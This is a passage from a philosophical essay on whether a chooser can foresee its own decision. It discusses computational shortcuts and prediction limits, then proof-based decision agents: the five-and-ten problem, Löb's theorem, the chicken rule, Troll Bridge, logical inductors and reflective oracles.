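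But a remainder after division by 7 is always between 0 and 6, so red gets at least 7 points in every round and green at most 6. Red must therefore win. A routine that inspects code for limits of this kind might reach this conclusion in a hundred steps, without running any rounds. If Ada has such a routine and uses it first, she knows her choice 999,900 steps earlier than she would by counting.

This is consistent with Lloyd's theorem, because the routine doesn't work for every decider. If we delete the extra 7 points for red, both buttons get between 0 and 6 points in each round, and we can no longer tell from those limits which one wins. But we can use another short cut, because both series of remainders repeat every seven rounds. In each cycle red gains 14 points and green gains 21, and in the four rounds left over at the end, each gains 9. Green therefore wins by 1,499,997 points to 1,000,001.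 We could change the code again so that this short cut fails too. Lloyd's theorem implies that no collection of short cuts will cover every program, but Ada needs only one that works for her.

A short proof may also be hard to find. Even if the proof is only 100 bits long, Ada can't search through all $2^{100}$ strings of that length. Whether she can foresee her choice depends on how much structure her code has and whether she has a routine that recognises it.

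### Foreknowledge or an earlier decision

One could object that Ada makes her decision at step 100 rather than foreseeing it. Her code compares the two buttons by their points, and the proof shows which has more, so she seems to have finished the comparison in a faster way.

This description is right if she stops there and presses red because of the proof. But suppose she again stores the result in a file that her choosing routine never reads, and counts anyway. We can then test her as we tested greedy John. Changing the word in the file to "green" doesn't change what she presses, but if we give green ten million extra points halfway through the count, she presses green. So the count is her decision, and the file contains foreknowledge of it.

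This separation is harder in a person. Someone who sees that one job is better than another in every respect usually decides immediately, and it would be odd to call her undecided because she plans to go through the list again. Hieronymi made a similar concession about a woman who predicts her choice by thinking about the salary and the work. If a shortcut works by comparing the merits of the options, taking it may well amount to deciding earlier.

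But some short cuts let a chooser know its decision before it has compared the options. Suppose Ada's programmer made a mistake in the last line and wrote `red > 0` instead of `red > green`. Red gets points in the first round and never loses any, so Ada can prove that she will choose red. Like Ruth, she can know what she will choose without knowing whether red is better than green.

Clech (2026), in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, gives a reason to think that even an unread file makes a difference. On Clech's account, an act is a genuine choice only if it is the first event to single out the option that the agent takes. If an exact answer is already present somewhere in the system, the later act merely carries it out. The paper also requires that earlier causes do not determine the choice, which excludes every deterministic program, however slow. But one of its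 theorems doesn't depend on this requirement. It shows that these three claims can't all be true:

- The act is the first event to single out the option.
- Installing a predictor that has no effect on the act can't change this.
- It is possible to install an exact predictor of this kind.

The proof is correct. If the predictor gives its answer first, the act is no longer the first event to single out an option, which contradicts what the second claim implies. Ada's unread file fits the third claim, so one of the other claims must be false. It would be strange if a file that has no effect on the count could stop the count from ending in a decision. The better conclusion is that a decision must be the event that settles which option the agent takes, but need not be the first event to single out that option.

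Clech then argues that no fast method could predict free acts exactly. This argument also requires the premise that any fast method could be installed without affecting the act. The paper states this premise without proving it, so it gives no independent reason to think that a fast predictor of Ada is impossible.

### Computers that belong to the world they predict

Lloyd's limits apply to computers that work step by step. In *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, David Wolpert proves that no physical computer can be sure of correctly predicting every other system before the event. This would be true even of an infinitely fast computer, or one more powerful than any Turing machine, the idealised computer that Lloyd uses to represent deciders.

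Speed is irrelevant because the proof doesn't depend on how many steps a computer takes. It treats a computer's input and output as facts about the history of the universe. When the computer answers "yes", for example, we know that the actual history is one of those in which it answers "yes". The proof then sets up a physical version of the liar paradox between two computers, like Ada's and Oscar's questions about each other's next answer. Even writing the correct prediction into a computer's memory beforehand wouldn't help.

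The same reasoning applies to devices meant to remember the past, observe the present or control the future without ever failing. It also applies to a "computer" that includes human beings, so people are certain to be wrong sometimes. Wolpert does assume that the universe could contain a second computer as powerful as the first, but he points out that this is true of any computer humans could build.

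His result, like the halting problem, is about whether a machine can be guaranteed to answer every question correctly. A machine might still predict every ordinary choice correctly and fail only when it is asked about another machine's answer to a question about its own answer.

### Alice's envelope

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts that computational limits matter much for freedom. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he argues that they can never prevent one agent, Alice, from predicting another, Bob, because she needs only a little more computing power than he has. If Bob's program takes $n^2$ steps on a problem of size $n$, a general simulator can reproduce its result in about $n^{2.0001}$ steps. For $n = 1{,}000$, that is 1,000,691 steps instead of a million. These formulas leave out constant factors, so the actual number of steps could be several times higher,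 but Alice can make up for this with a faster machine.

If telling Bob the prediction would change his choice, Alice can seal it in an envelope for him to open afterwards, or send it encrypted and keep the key until he has chosen. Aaronson thinks that if she did this reliably, Bob's view of himself would change as radically as if he had known the predictions in advance. He also thinks Alice's predictions are a greater threat to Bob's freedom than Bob's own would be. For these reasons, he sets computational obstacles aside and asks whether physics might prevent Alice from getting the information she needs about Bob's brain.

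This doesn't refute the claim that Bob can't foresee his own decision, since that claim allows Alice to foresee it. But it weakens one argument for the claim, because a chooser doesn't have to devote all her computing power to choosing. If Ada has a fast processor for forecasting and a slow one for comparing the buttons, the fast one can predict the slow one, just as Alice predicts Bob. It can't predict everything about Ada, because it would have to predict itself.

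Predicting people may not even require a simulation. Aaronson once wrote a program that asked users to press G or H in any order they liked and tried to guess the next key. It based each guess only on which key had usually followed the same recent sequence, yet it was right about 70 per cent of the time. He compares this with an experiment that used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press, four or more seconds in advance, and was right about 60 per cent of the time. Neither method is accurate enough to give anyone knowledge of a particular choice, but the guessing program shows that getting some information about a choice can take very little computing.

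### Whether a prediction must contain the chooser

Stephen Wolfram introduced the term *computational irreducibility* for processes whose outcome can be found only by following them in nearly full detail. He suggested that human decisions are like this and that this is why people seem to be free. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, describe a more exact version by Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye. A function $f$ is irreducible if every efficient program for $f(n)$ essentially has to compute $f(1), \ldots, f(n-1)$ as well. Ada's point totals are not irreducible in this sense, because she can work out the total after any number of rounds from the seven-round cycle.

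Krumm and Müller discuss Lloyd's argument alongside Wolfram's. They agree with Selmer Bringsjord's criticism that the lack of a short cut may explain why people feel free, but doesn't show whether they are. They illustrate this with John, an emotional cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. One morning he thinks of his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, scientists scanned his flat and his brain, put the data and a computer into a safe, and started a simulation. The simulation correctly gives the omelette as its result.

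Krumm and Müller argue that whether the simulation finishes before or after breakfast can't affect whether John is free, because either way the computer works from the same data and has no contact with his thoughts that morning. They think we should ask instead whether the simulation contains something that corresponds to those thoughts. If it computed his choice of the omelette in some unrelated way, John might worry that his feelings had nothing to do with the choice. But if every successful simulation must also go through his memories of his wife, those memories are in a good sense the source of the choice. They call this *computational sourcehood*.

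A universal computer can run any program. Krumm and Müller conjecture that, for most programs, it can get the right output only by some form of step-by-step simulation. Standard textbook designs work this way, but Krumm and Müller have not proved that all universal computers must, and they say that even finding the right formulation is difficult. They also allow for exceptions, such as programs with obvious inefficiencies. Ada's 500,000 rounds are an example.

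Whether the simulation finishes before the decision matters a great deal for foreknowledge, though not for freedom. But sourcehood does bear on whether an early calculation is foreknowledge or an earlier decision. Suppose Ada's comparison has no shortcut, and she simulates all of it at eleven. If the simulation has to reproduce everything that matters in her deliberation, then arguably she has deliberated at eleven and will only repeat herself at ten to twelve. Someone who holds that deciding must start from ignorance could then accept that she knows the result early, and say that she knows it because she has already decided.

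That reply would not cover every case, even if the conjecture were true. The conjecture is about a computer that can reproduce the output of *any* program on any input. A friend who only wants to predict John's breakfast could see on the calendar that it is his wedding anniversary and remember that he makes the Canadian omelette every year. John could check the same calendar the night before and have good grounds for expecting the omelette before going through the thoughts that will lead him to make it.

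## Programs that search for proofs about their own choice

Ada could prove that red would win her 500,000-round count before she ran it, but the proof played no part in her choice. A proof-based agent chooses by proving things about itself. It has its own source code and that of the world it acts in. For each action $a$, it searches for a proof that if it takes $a$, the payoff is $u$. It then takes the action with the highest proven payoff.

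These agents come from updateless decision theory, or UDT, in which an agent asks what would follow if its program produced one output rather than another. Vladimir Slepnev's post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) applies the idea to Newcomb's problem. Ada can take a closed box alone or take it with an open box that holds \$1,000. A predictor has run a copy of her code and put \$1 million in the closed box only if the copy took that box alone. Ada and the copy are the same program, so they do the same thing. From the code of this world, Ada proves that she gets \$1 million if she takes only the closed box and \$1,000 if she takes both, so she takes only the closed box.

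The same method can fail on a much easier choice. Suppose Ada can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and this is her world:

```python
def payoff():
    if ada() == "ten":
        return 10
    return 5
```

Ada may find a valid proof that she would get nothing if she took the ten, and so take the five. Decision theorists call this the five-and-ten problem.

### Löb's theorem

Let $S$ be the system in which Ada looks for proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Write $S \vdash \varphi$ for "$S$ proves $\varphi$". Logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, so there are also statements *inside* $S$ about what $S$ proves. Write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement inside $S$ that $S$ proves $\varphi$. Löb's theorem is then

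$$\text{if } S \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } S \vdash \varphi.$$

In words, if $S$ can prove the statement "if $S$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true", then $S$ proves $\varphi$. This is surprising because one would expect a trustworthy system to be able to prove such a conditional for any statement. According to the theorem, it can do so only for statements it proves anyway.

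The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose $S$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, and let $S'$ be $S$ with $\neg\varphi$ added as an axiom. Then $S'$ proves $\neg\Box\varphi$, the statement that $S$ doesn't prove $\varphi$. Since $S'$ is inconsistent only if $S$ proves $\varphi$, $S'$ has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, $S'$ must therefore be inconsistent, so $S$ proves $\varphi$.

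### How Ada comes to take the five

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) derives the bad choice line by line. He gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether $S$ proves any given statement. No ordinary computer could do this, but the agent is still deterministic.

Suppose Ada tests possible payoffs for each bill in a fixed order, and records the first one that $S$ proves. For the five she tests 5 first. For the ten she tests 0 first and 10 later. She then takes the bill with the higher recorded payoff. Let $F$ stand for "Ada takes the five", $T$ for "Ada takes the ten", and $U$ for her payoff. The following reasoning takes place inside $S$:

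1. The code of the world implies $F \rightarrow U = 5$. Ada tests this payoff first, so she records 5 for the five.
2. Suppose that $S$ proves she will take the five: $\Box F$.
3. She takes only one bill, so $S$ also proves that she won't take the ten: $\Box\neg T$.
4. In logic, an "if–then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. From $\neg T$, $S$ can therefore infer that if she takes the ten, she gets nothing: $\Box(T \rightarrow U = 0)$.
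5. Ada tests 0 first for the ten, so she records 0.
6. Since 5 is more than 0, she takes the five: $F$.

Steps 2 to 6 prove $\Box F \rightarrow F$, so $S$ proves $F$ by Löb's theorem. The supposition in step 2 is therefore true, and Ada records 0 for the ten and takes the five.

Given $\neg T$, $S$ can prove anything about what happens if Ada takes the ten, including that she would get a million dollars and that she would get 10. These statements don't contradict each other, since each is true just because she doesn't take the ten. But Ada uses them as if they described what would happen if she took it. Benson-Tilsen calls such statements spurious counterfactuals.

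Here certainty about a choice damages an agent's assessment of the alternative, as Levi's claim that certainty removes options might suggest. But this depends on the order of Ada's tests. If she first tests whether the ten pays 10, she records 10 and takes the ten. Benson-Tilsen points out that the bad proof also requires $S$ to include information about this order. Without it, $S$ could not derive "Ada will find the proof that the ten pays 0 before the proof that it pays 10" from "there is a proof that the ten pays 0".

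### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy that people call "playing chicken with the universe". Slepnev's agent uses it as follows:

1. If $S$ proves that you will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff for each action such that $S$ proves you would get it if you took that action.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Suppose $S$ is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Then it never proves that Ada won't take the ten. If it did, the rule would make her take the ten, or the five if $S$ had also proved that she wouldn't take the five and she checked the five first. Either way, she would take a bill that $S$ had proved she wouldn't take, so $S$ would have proved something false.

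For the same reason, $S$ never proves that she won't take the five. It also can't prove which bill she *will* take, because it would then follow that she won't take the other. So, for a sound $S$,

$$S \nvdash \neg F, \qquad S \nvdash \neg T, \qquad S \nvdash T, \qquad S \nvdash F.$$

The bad proof about the ten is now impossible. $S$ proves from the code of the world that the ten pays 10. If it also proved that the ten pays 0, it could prove that Ada won't take the ten, and we have just seen that it can't. So Ada records 5 for the five and 10 for the ten, and takes the ten whatever order she tests the payoffs in.

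### Who can prove what Ada will do

The last two paragraphs prove that Ada takes the ten. This proof assumes that $S$ is sound, so $S$ can't reproduce it, because $S$ can't prove its own soundness. But if $S$ is Peano arithmetic and Oscar uses standard set theory, which proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, then he can prove at eleven that Ada will take the ten at noon.

This resembles MacKay's asymmetry between observers and the chooser, since Oscar can reach a conclusion that Ada's proof system can't. But MacKay thought the asymmetry followed from the way any chooser's brain holds its beliefs. Here a programmer created the agent's ignorance by adding one instruction, and could remove it by deleting that instruction.

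The theorem also covers only what $S$ proves, not everything Ada might know. A programmer could give her a second routine that uses set theory, and store its result in a file that the choosing routine never reads. Ada would then have a proof that she will take the ten, and she would still take it, because the chicken rule checks only $S$. If the programmer made the rule check set theory too, set theory could no longer prove her choice either (assuming it is sound), and Oscar would need a stronger system. If someone added "Ada will take the ten" to $S$ as an axiom, $S$ would prove that she won't take the five, and the rule would make her take the five. Ada is therefore a contrary chooser only towards the system that her rule checks.

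She doesn't need the rule to choose well. Benson-Tilsen proves that his agents are guaranteed to make the best choice, whatever the actions' real payoffs, if they first test, for every action, a payoff at least as high as any possible one. He says this is analogous to playing chicken. If $S$ proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, it would also prove that the action had the highest payoff, and the agent would be inclined to take it.

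Suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, Ada tests 10 first for both bills, and she takes the ten if there is a tie. $S$ can prove that the ten pays 10, that she will record this, and that no payoff can be higher. So $S$ proves that she will take the ten and therefore won't take the five. From this it also proves the spurious claim that the five pays 10. The bills are now tied, so she takes the ten. $S$ has proved her choice in advance, and the choice is still the right one.

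Benson-Tilsen has reservations about the chicken rule too. An agent that follows it seems to undermine its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its code. Still, his results suggest that agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs may need some device like it. These agents need a defence against spurious proofs, but that doesn't always require ignorance of their own choice.

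### Short proofs and long ones

A real program has no oracle and must stop searching at some point. An earlier version of Slepnev's agent searched for proofs up to a fixed length. He objects that a programmer can't tell from the world's code what this length should be. If the agent has no limit and stops at the first proof it finds for each action, it may find a spurious proof before the right one.

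Perhaps the agent could trust short proofs more than long ones. Suppose the proof that the ten pays 10 takes 100 symbols, because it only requires reading the `payoff` function, while the proof that it pays 0 needs Löb's theorem and takes 10,000. If Ada tries shorter proofs first, she finds the right payoff. A reader of Slepnev's post suggested a rule like this, which would reject a claim about an action if the shortest proof of the claim works by proving that the agent won't take that action.

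Slepnev replied that someone could tamper with the proof system to make some proofs longer than others. For instance, new axioms might make every proof about the `payoff` function at least 20,000 symbols long, without changing which statements $S$ can prove. The spurious proof might then be the shorter one. Ada's choice would depend on how somebody wrote the axioms, which has nothing to do with the value of the two bills.

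### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge* presents a harder problem, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat. Ada can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 to her, or stay where she is, which is worth 0. If she crosses and $S$ is inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge, and crossing is worth −10 instead of 10.

Suppose Ada uses the chicken rule and checks crossing first. Let $C$ stand for "Ada crosses" and $B$ for "if Ada crosses, her payoff is −10". The argument inside $S$ goes:

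1. Suppose $S$ proves $B$.
2. Suppose Ada crosses anyway. She would not have done so by comparing −10 with 0, so the chicken rule must have made her cross. This means that $S$ proves she won't cross.
3. $S$ can check that this proof exists and that the rule makes her act on it, so $S$ also proves that she *will* cross. $S$ is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and her payoff is −10.
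5. So if $S$ proves $B$, then $B$ is true: $\Box B \rightarrow B$.

By Löb's theorem, $S$ proves $B$, so Ada stays where she is.

Ada's choice to stay put is defensible for an agent that relies only on proofs, because she can't prove that $S$ is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. Demski objects to her reason for staying, which is a proof that the bridge would explode if she crossed, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski thinks she ought to be unsure what would happen.

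A reader of the post thought the chooser's reasoning was sane, because she would cross only if she had proved that crossing was a good idea. She would then have proved that $S$ is consistent, which $S$ can prove only if it is inconsistent. A reply compares this with chess, where a player should work out what a move leads to before deciding that only a lunatic would make it. Otherwise she may reason in a circle, avoiding the move only because it looks insane when it looks insane only because she avoids it.

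Using probabilities doesn't automatically solve the problem. Suppose Ada gives probability 1 to everything $S$ proves and takes the action with the higher expected payoff, except that she crosses at once if her probability of crossing is zero. The troll now blows up the bridge only if she crosses because of this exception. A similar argument shows that $S$ proves that crossing leads to the explosion, so she is certain that it does. She would stay put even if the explosion reduced her payoff by only 0.000001, although crossing would then be worth about 9.9 on average if she were 99 per cent sure that the bridge was safe.

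Eisenstat originally made the argument in reply to the idea of trusting short proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives it in abstract form, with an agent that gets 0 if it takes action 1 while its theory is inconsistent. Adding the assumption that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0 produces a theory that proves its own consistency, so the enlarged theory must be inconsistent. The original theory therefore proves that the agent gets 0 if it takes action 1, without first proving that the agent won't take it.

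Demski calls the result a catch-22. Without the chicken rule, agents find spurious proofs like the one about the ten-dollar bill, and with the rule they are misled by the proof about the bridge. He allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard, in which case agents will remain vulnerable to it. This vulnerability is a serious objection to the rule as a method of choosing, but it doesn't affect the theorem that a sound $S$ can't prove what an agent that follows the rule will choose.

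### Probabilities about one's own actions

An agent that uses probabilities has a version of the five-and-ten problem if it is certain that it won't take the ten. Its expected payoff given that it takes the ten is then undefined, as in Gallow's example of the two boxes. Demski describes several rules, similar to the chicken rule, that prevent this. Ada could take any action whose probability she puts at zero, or below some small threshold. She could also explore at random. If she normally takes the ten but tosses a coin to decide on one day in a hundred, she takes it 99.5 per cent of the time, so she can be very confident that she will take it, but not certain.

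A deterministic agent can be in a similar position. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called a logical inductor, which gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats a probability as a price. A share in a statement is worth \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.7 means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 70 cents. The prices change from day to day as a separate process proves more statements. A program is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such programs exist.

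Suppose Ada uses a logical inductor and chooses between the two bills every day. Let $F_n$ stand for "Ada takes the five on day $n$" and $P_n(F_n)$ for the probability she gives this on day $n$. She takes the five if this probability is below 1 per cent, and the ten otherwise:

$$F_n \leftrightarrow P_n(F_n) < 0.01.$$

If she is sure that she won't take the five, she takes it, and if she thinks she might well take it, she doesn't. One of Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems covers exactly this kind of statement, and it implies that

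$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P_n(F_n) = 0.01.$$

Traders would buy shares in $F_n$ if the price were clearly below one cent and sell them if it were clearly above. The price therefore settles so close to one cent that no efficient method can predict whether it will be above or below. *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer paper on the theory, includes a result which implies that the share of days on which Ada takes the five keeps returning close to 1 per cent.

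Ada is deterministic and knows her own rule. Her probabilities are well calibrated, since the chance she gives to taking the five is about how often she takes it. She still can't predict which days she will take it. On the other days, she correctly expects to take the ten, with 99 per cent confidence. If her threshold were 50 per cent, she would be a contrary chooser. Her probability would approach one half, and she could learn almost nothing about her choice from it.

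These limits come from her rule for choosing. Suppose instead that she makes a long calculation each day, and that $S$ can prove it will always end with her taking the ten. Then the probability a logical inductor assigns on day $n$ to her taking the ten that day approaches 1 as $n$ grows. This holds even if the separate process won't prove that she takes it until much later, so Ada can learn the pattern in her choices faster than she can calculate them.

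The guarantee concerns the long run and doesn't cover any particular day. *Logical Induction* points out that a program would still be a logical inductor if all its probabilities were set to zero on day 23. Garrabrant and colleagues add that a logical inductor is not a method for making decisions, and that it is unclear whether it has sensible beliefs about what would follow if a false statement were true. An agent that never takes the ten needs such beliefs to decide whether it should. Demski reports, without including the proof, that agents built on logical inductors also fail at Troll Bridge. They may cross safely for a long time, then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing.

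*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent will keep its own properties over time. Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle for agents that had to *prove* that their actions would meet some standard, but Stuart Armstrong noted that this obstacle doesn't arise in the same way for agents that reason with probabilities. Troll Bridge shows that reasoning with probabilities doesn't avoid the problem in every decision.

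### An oracle that answers at random

A logical inductor handles a contrary rule by assigning probabilities that get ever closer to the threshold. A reflective oracle answers questions about what a program is likely to do, even when the program consults the same oracle. It can handle a contrary rule exactly, by answering at random.

Suppose Ada chooses between the red and green buttons by asking the oracle, "Is the probability that I press green more than one half?" She presses red if it answers yes and green if it answers no. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is more than one half and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random. Let $r$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. Ada then presses green with probability $1 - r$.

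- If $1 - r$ were more than one half, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then $r$ would be 1 and she would never press green.
- If $1 - r$ were less than one half, it would have to answer no every time. Then $r$ would be 0 and she would always press green.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so $1 - r$ must be exactly one half. The oracle answers yes half the time, and each answer is allowed. This is a fixed point in probabilities of the kind that Grunberg and Modigliani used for public forecasts, but it means Ada is no longer deterministic. She also doesn't learn how the oracle's random choice comes out until she hears the answer.

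If she instead presses green whenever the answer is yes, there are three solutions: $r = 0$, $1/2$ or $1$. The oracle can then give her a true answer that also determines what she does. If she presses green whatever the answer, the oracle always answers yes, so she can learn from it what she will choose.

The hard part is finding a single oracle that gives acceptable answers to every such question about every such program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reports that Fallenstein and colleagues proved such an oracle exists. Leike and colleagues later showed that a program can approximate some of these oracles by making guesses that eventually settle on the right answers.

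### Agents that predict themselves along with the world

Most theories of learning agents treat the agent as separate from the world it predicts. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their own actions together with their observations. Such an agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses about its "universe", each of which covers both its own behaviour and its surroundings. It updates these probabilities after each action and observation.

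Suppose Ada starts out thinking it equally likely that she always takes the ten and that she decides each day by tossing a fair coin. If she tossed a coin, she would take the ten on ten days in a row with probability $1/1024$. After taking the ten on ten days, she therefore gives the coin hypothesis probability $1/1025$. The probability she gives to taking the five on the eleventh day is half of this, or 1 in 2,050. It roughly halves each further day she takes the ten, but it never reaches zero.

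Meulemans and colleagues require this kind of doubt, which they call a "grain of uncertainty". Their agents must give every sequence of actions and observations a probability above zero. An agent meets this requirement if its hypotheses include one on which everything happens at random. Without this doubt, the agent's expectations about some actions would be undefined. The requirement partly replaces the chicken rule, without making the agent defy its own predictions.

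They also prove that the agent's predictions of its own actions converge to what it actually does, provided it gave some probability from the start to a hypothesis that correctly describes the whole universe, including itself. This condition is hard to meet because the agent's behaviour depends on its hypotheses, so adding a correct description of its behaviour can change that behaviour. In concurrent work on a related agent, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) found that the agent's own behaviour lay outside its hypotheses, which were limited to those that a program can approximate from below. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles, and a similar device of their own, to construct sets of hypotheses that do include the agent.

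Their agents use self-prediction in different ways. One design ignores its predictions of its own actions when it plans, and looks for the actions with the best expected results. Those predictions are like the file that Ada's choosing routine never reads. Another design compares its present options by predicting what it will do afterwards. An agent of this kind, deciding whether to phone her mother today, would predict what she would later decide to say. She would not use a prediction of her present choice as a reason for making it.

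The agents treat their own actions as evidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If Ada plays against an exact copy of herself, her cooperating is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this makes it rational for her to cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues apply the same idea to universes in which everything, including the agent's choices, is determined from the start. The agent doesn't know which of these universes it is in. For each action it considers, it sets aside every universe in which it does something else and looks at the payoffs in the rest. It then takes the action with the best payoffs. They say that the agent acts as if its actions decided which universe it lives in, although the universe was fixed all along.

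An agent like this can become almost certain of a choice before making it and still compare its options in the usual way. But its forecasts take time to converge. The theorem doesn't show that the agent can foresee its first decision, and it doesn't give a day by which the forecasts will be good enough to count as knowledge.
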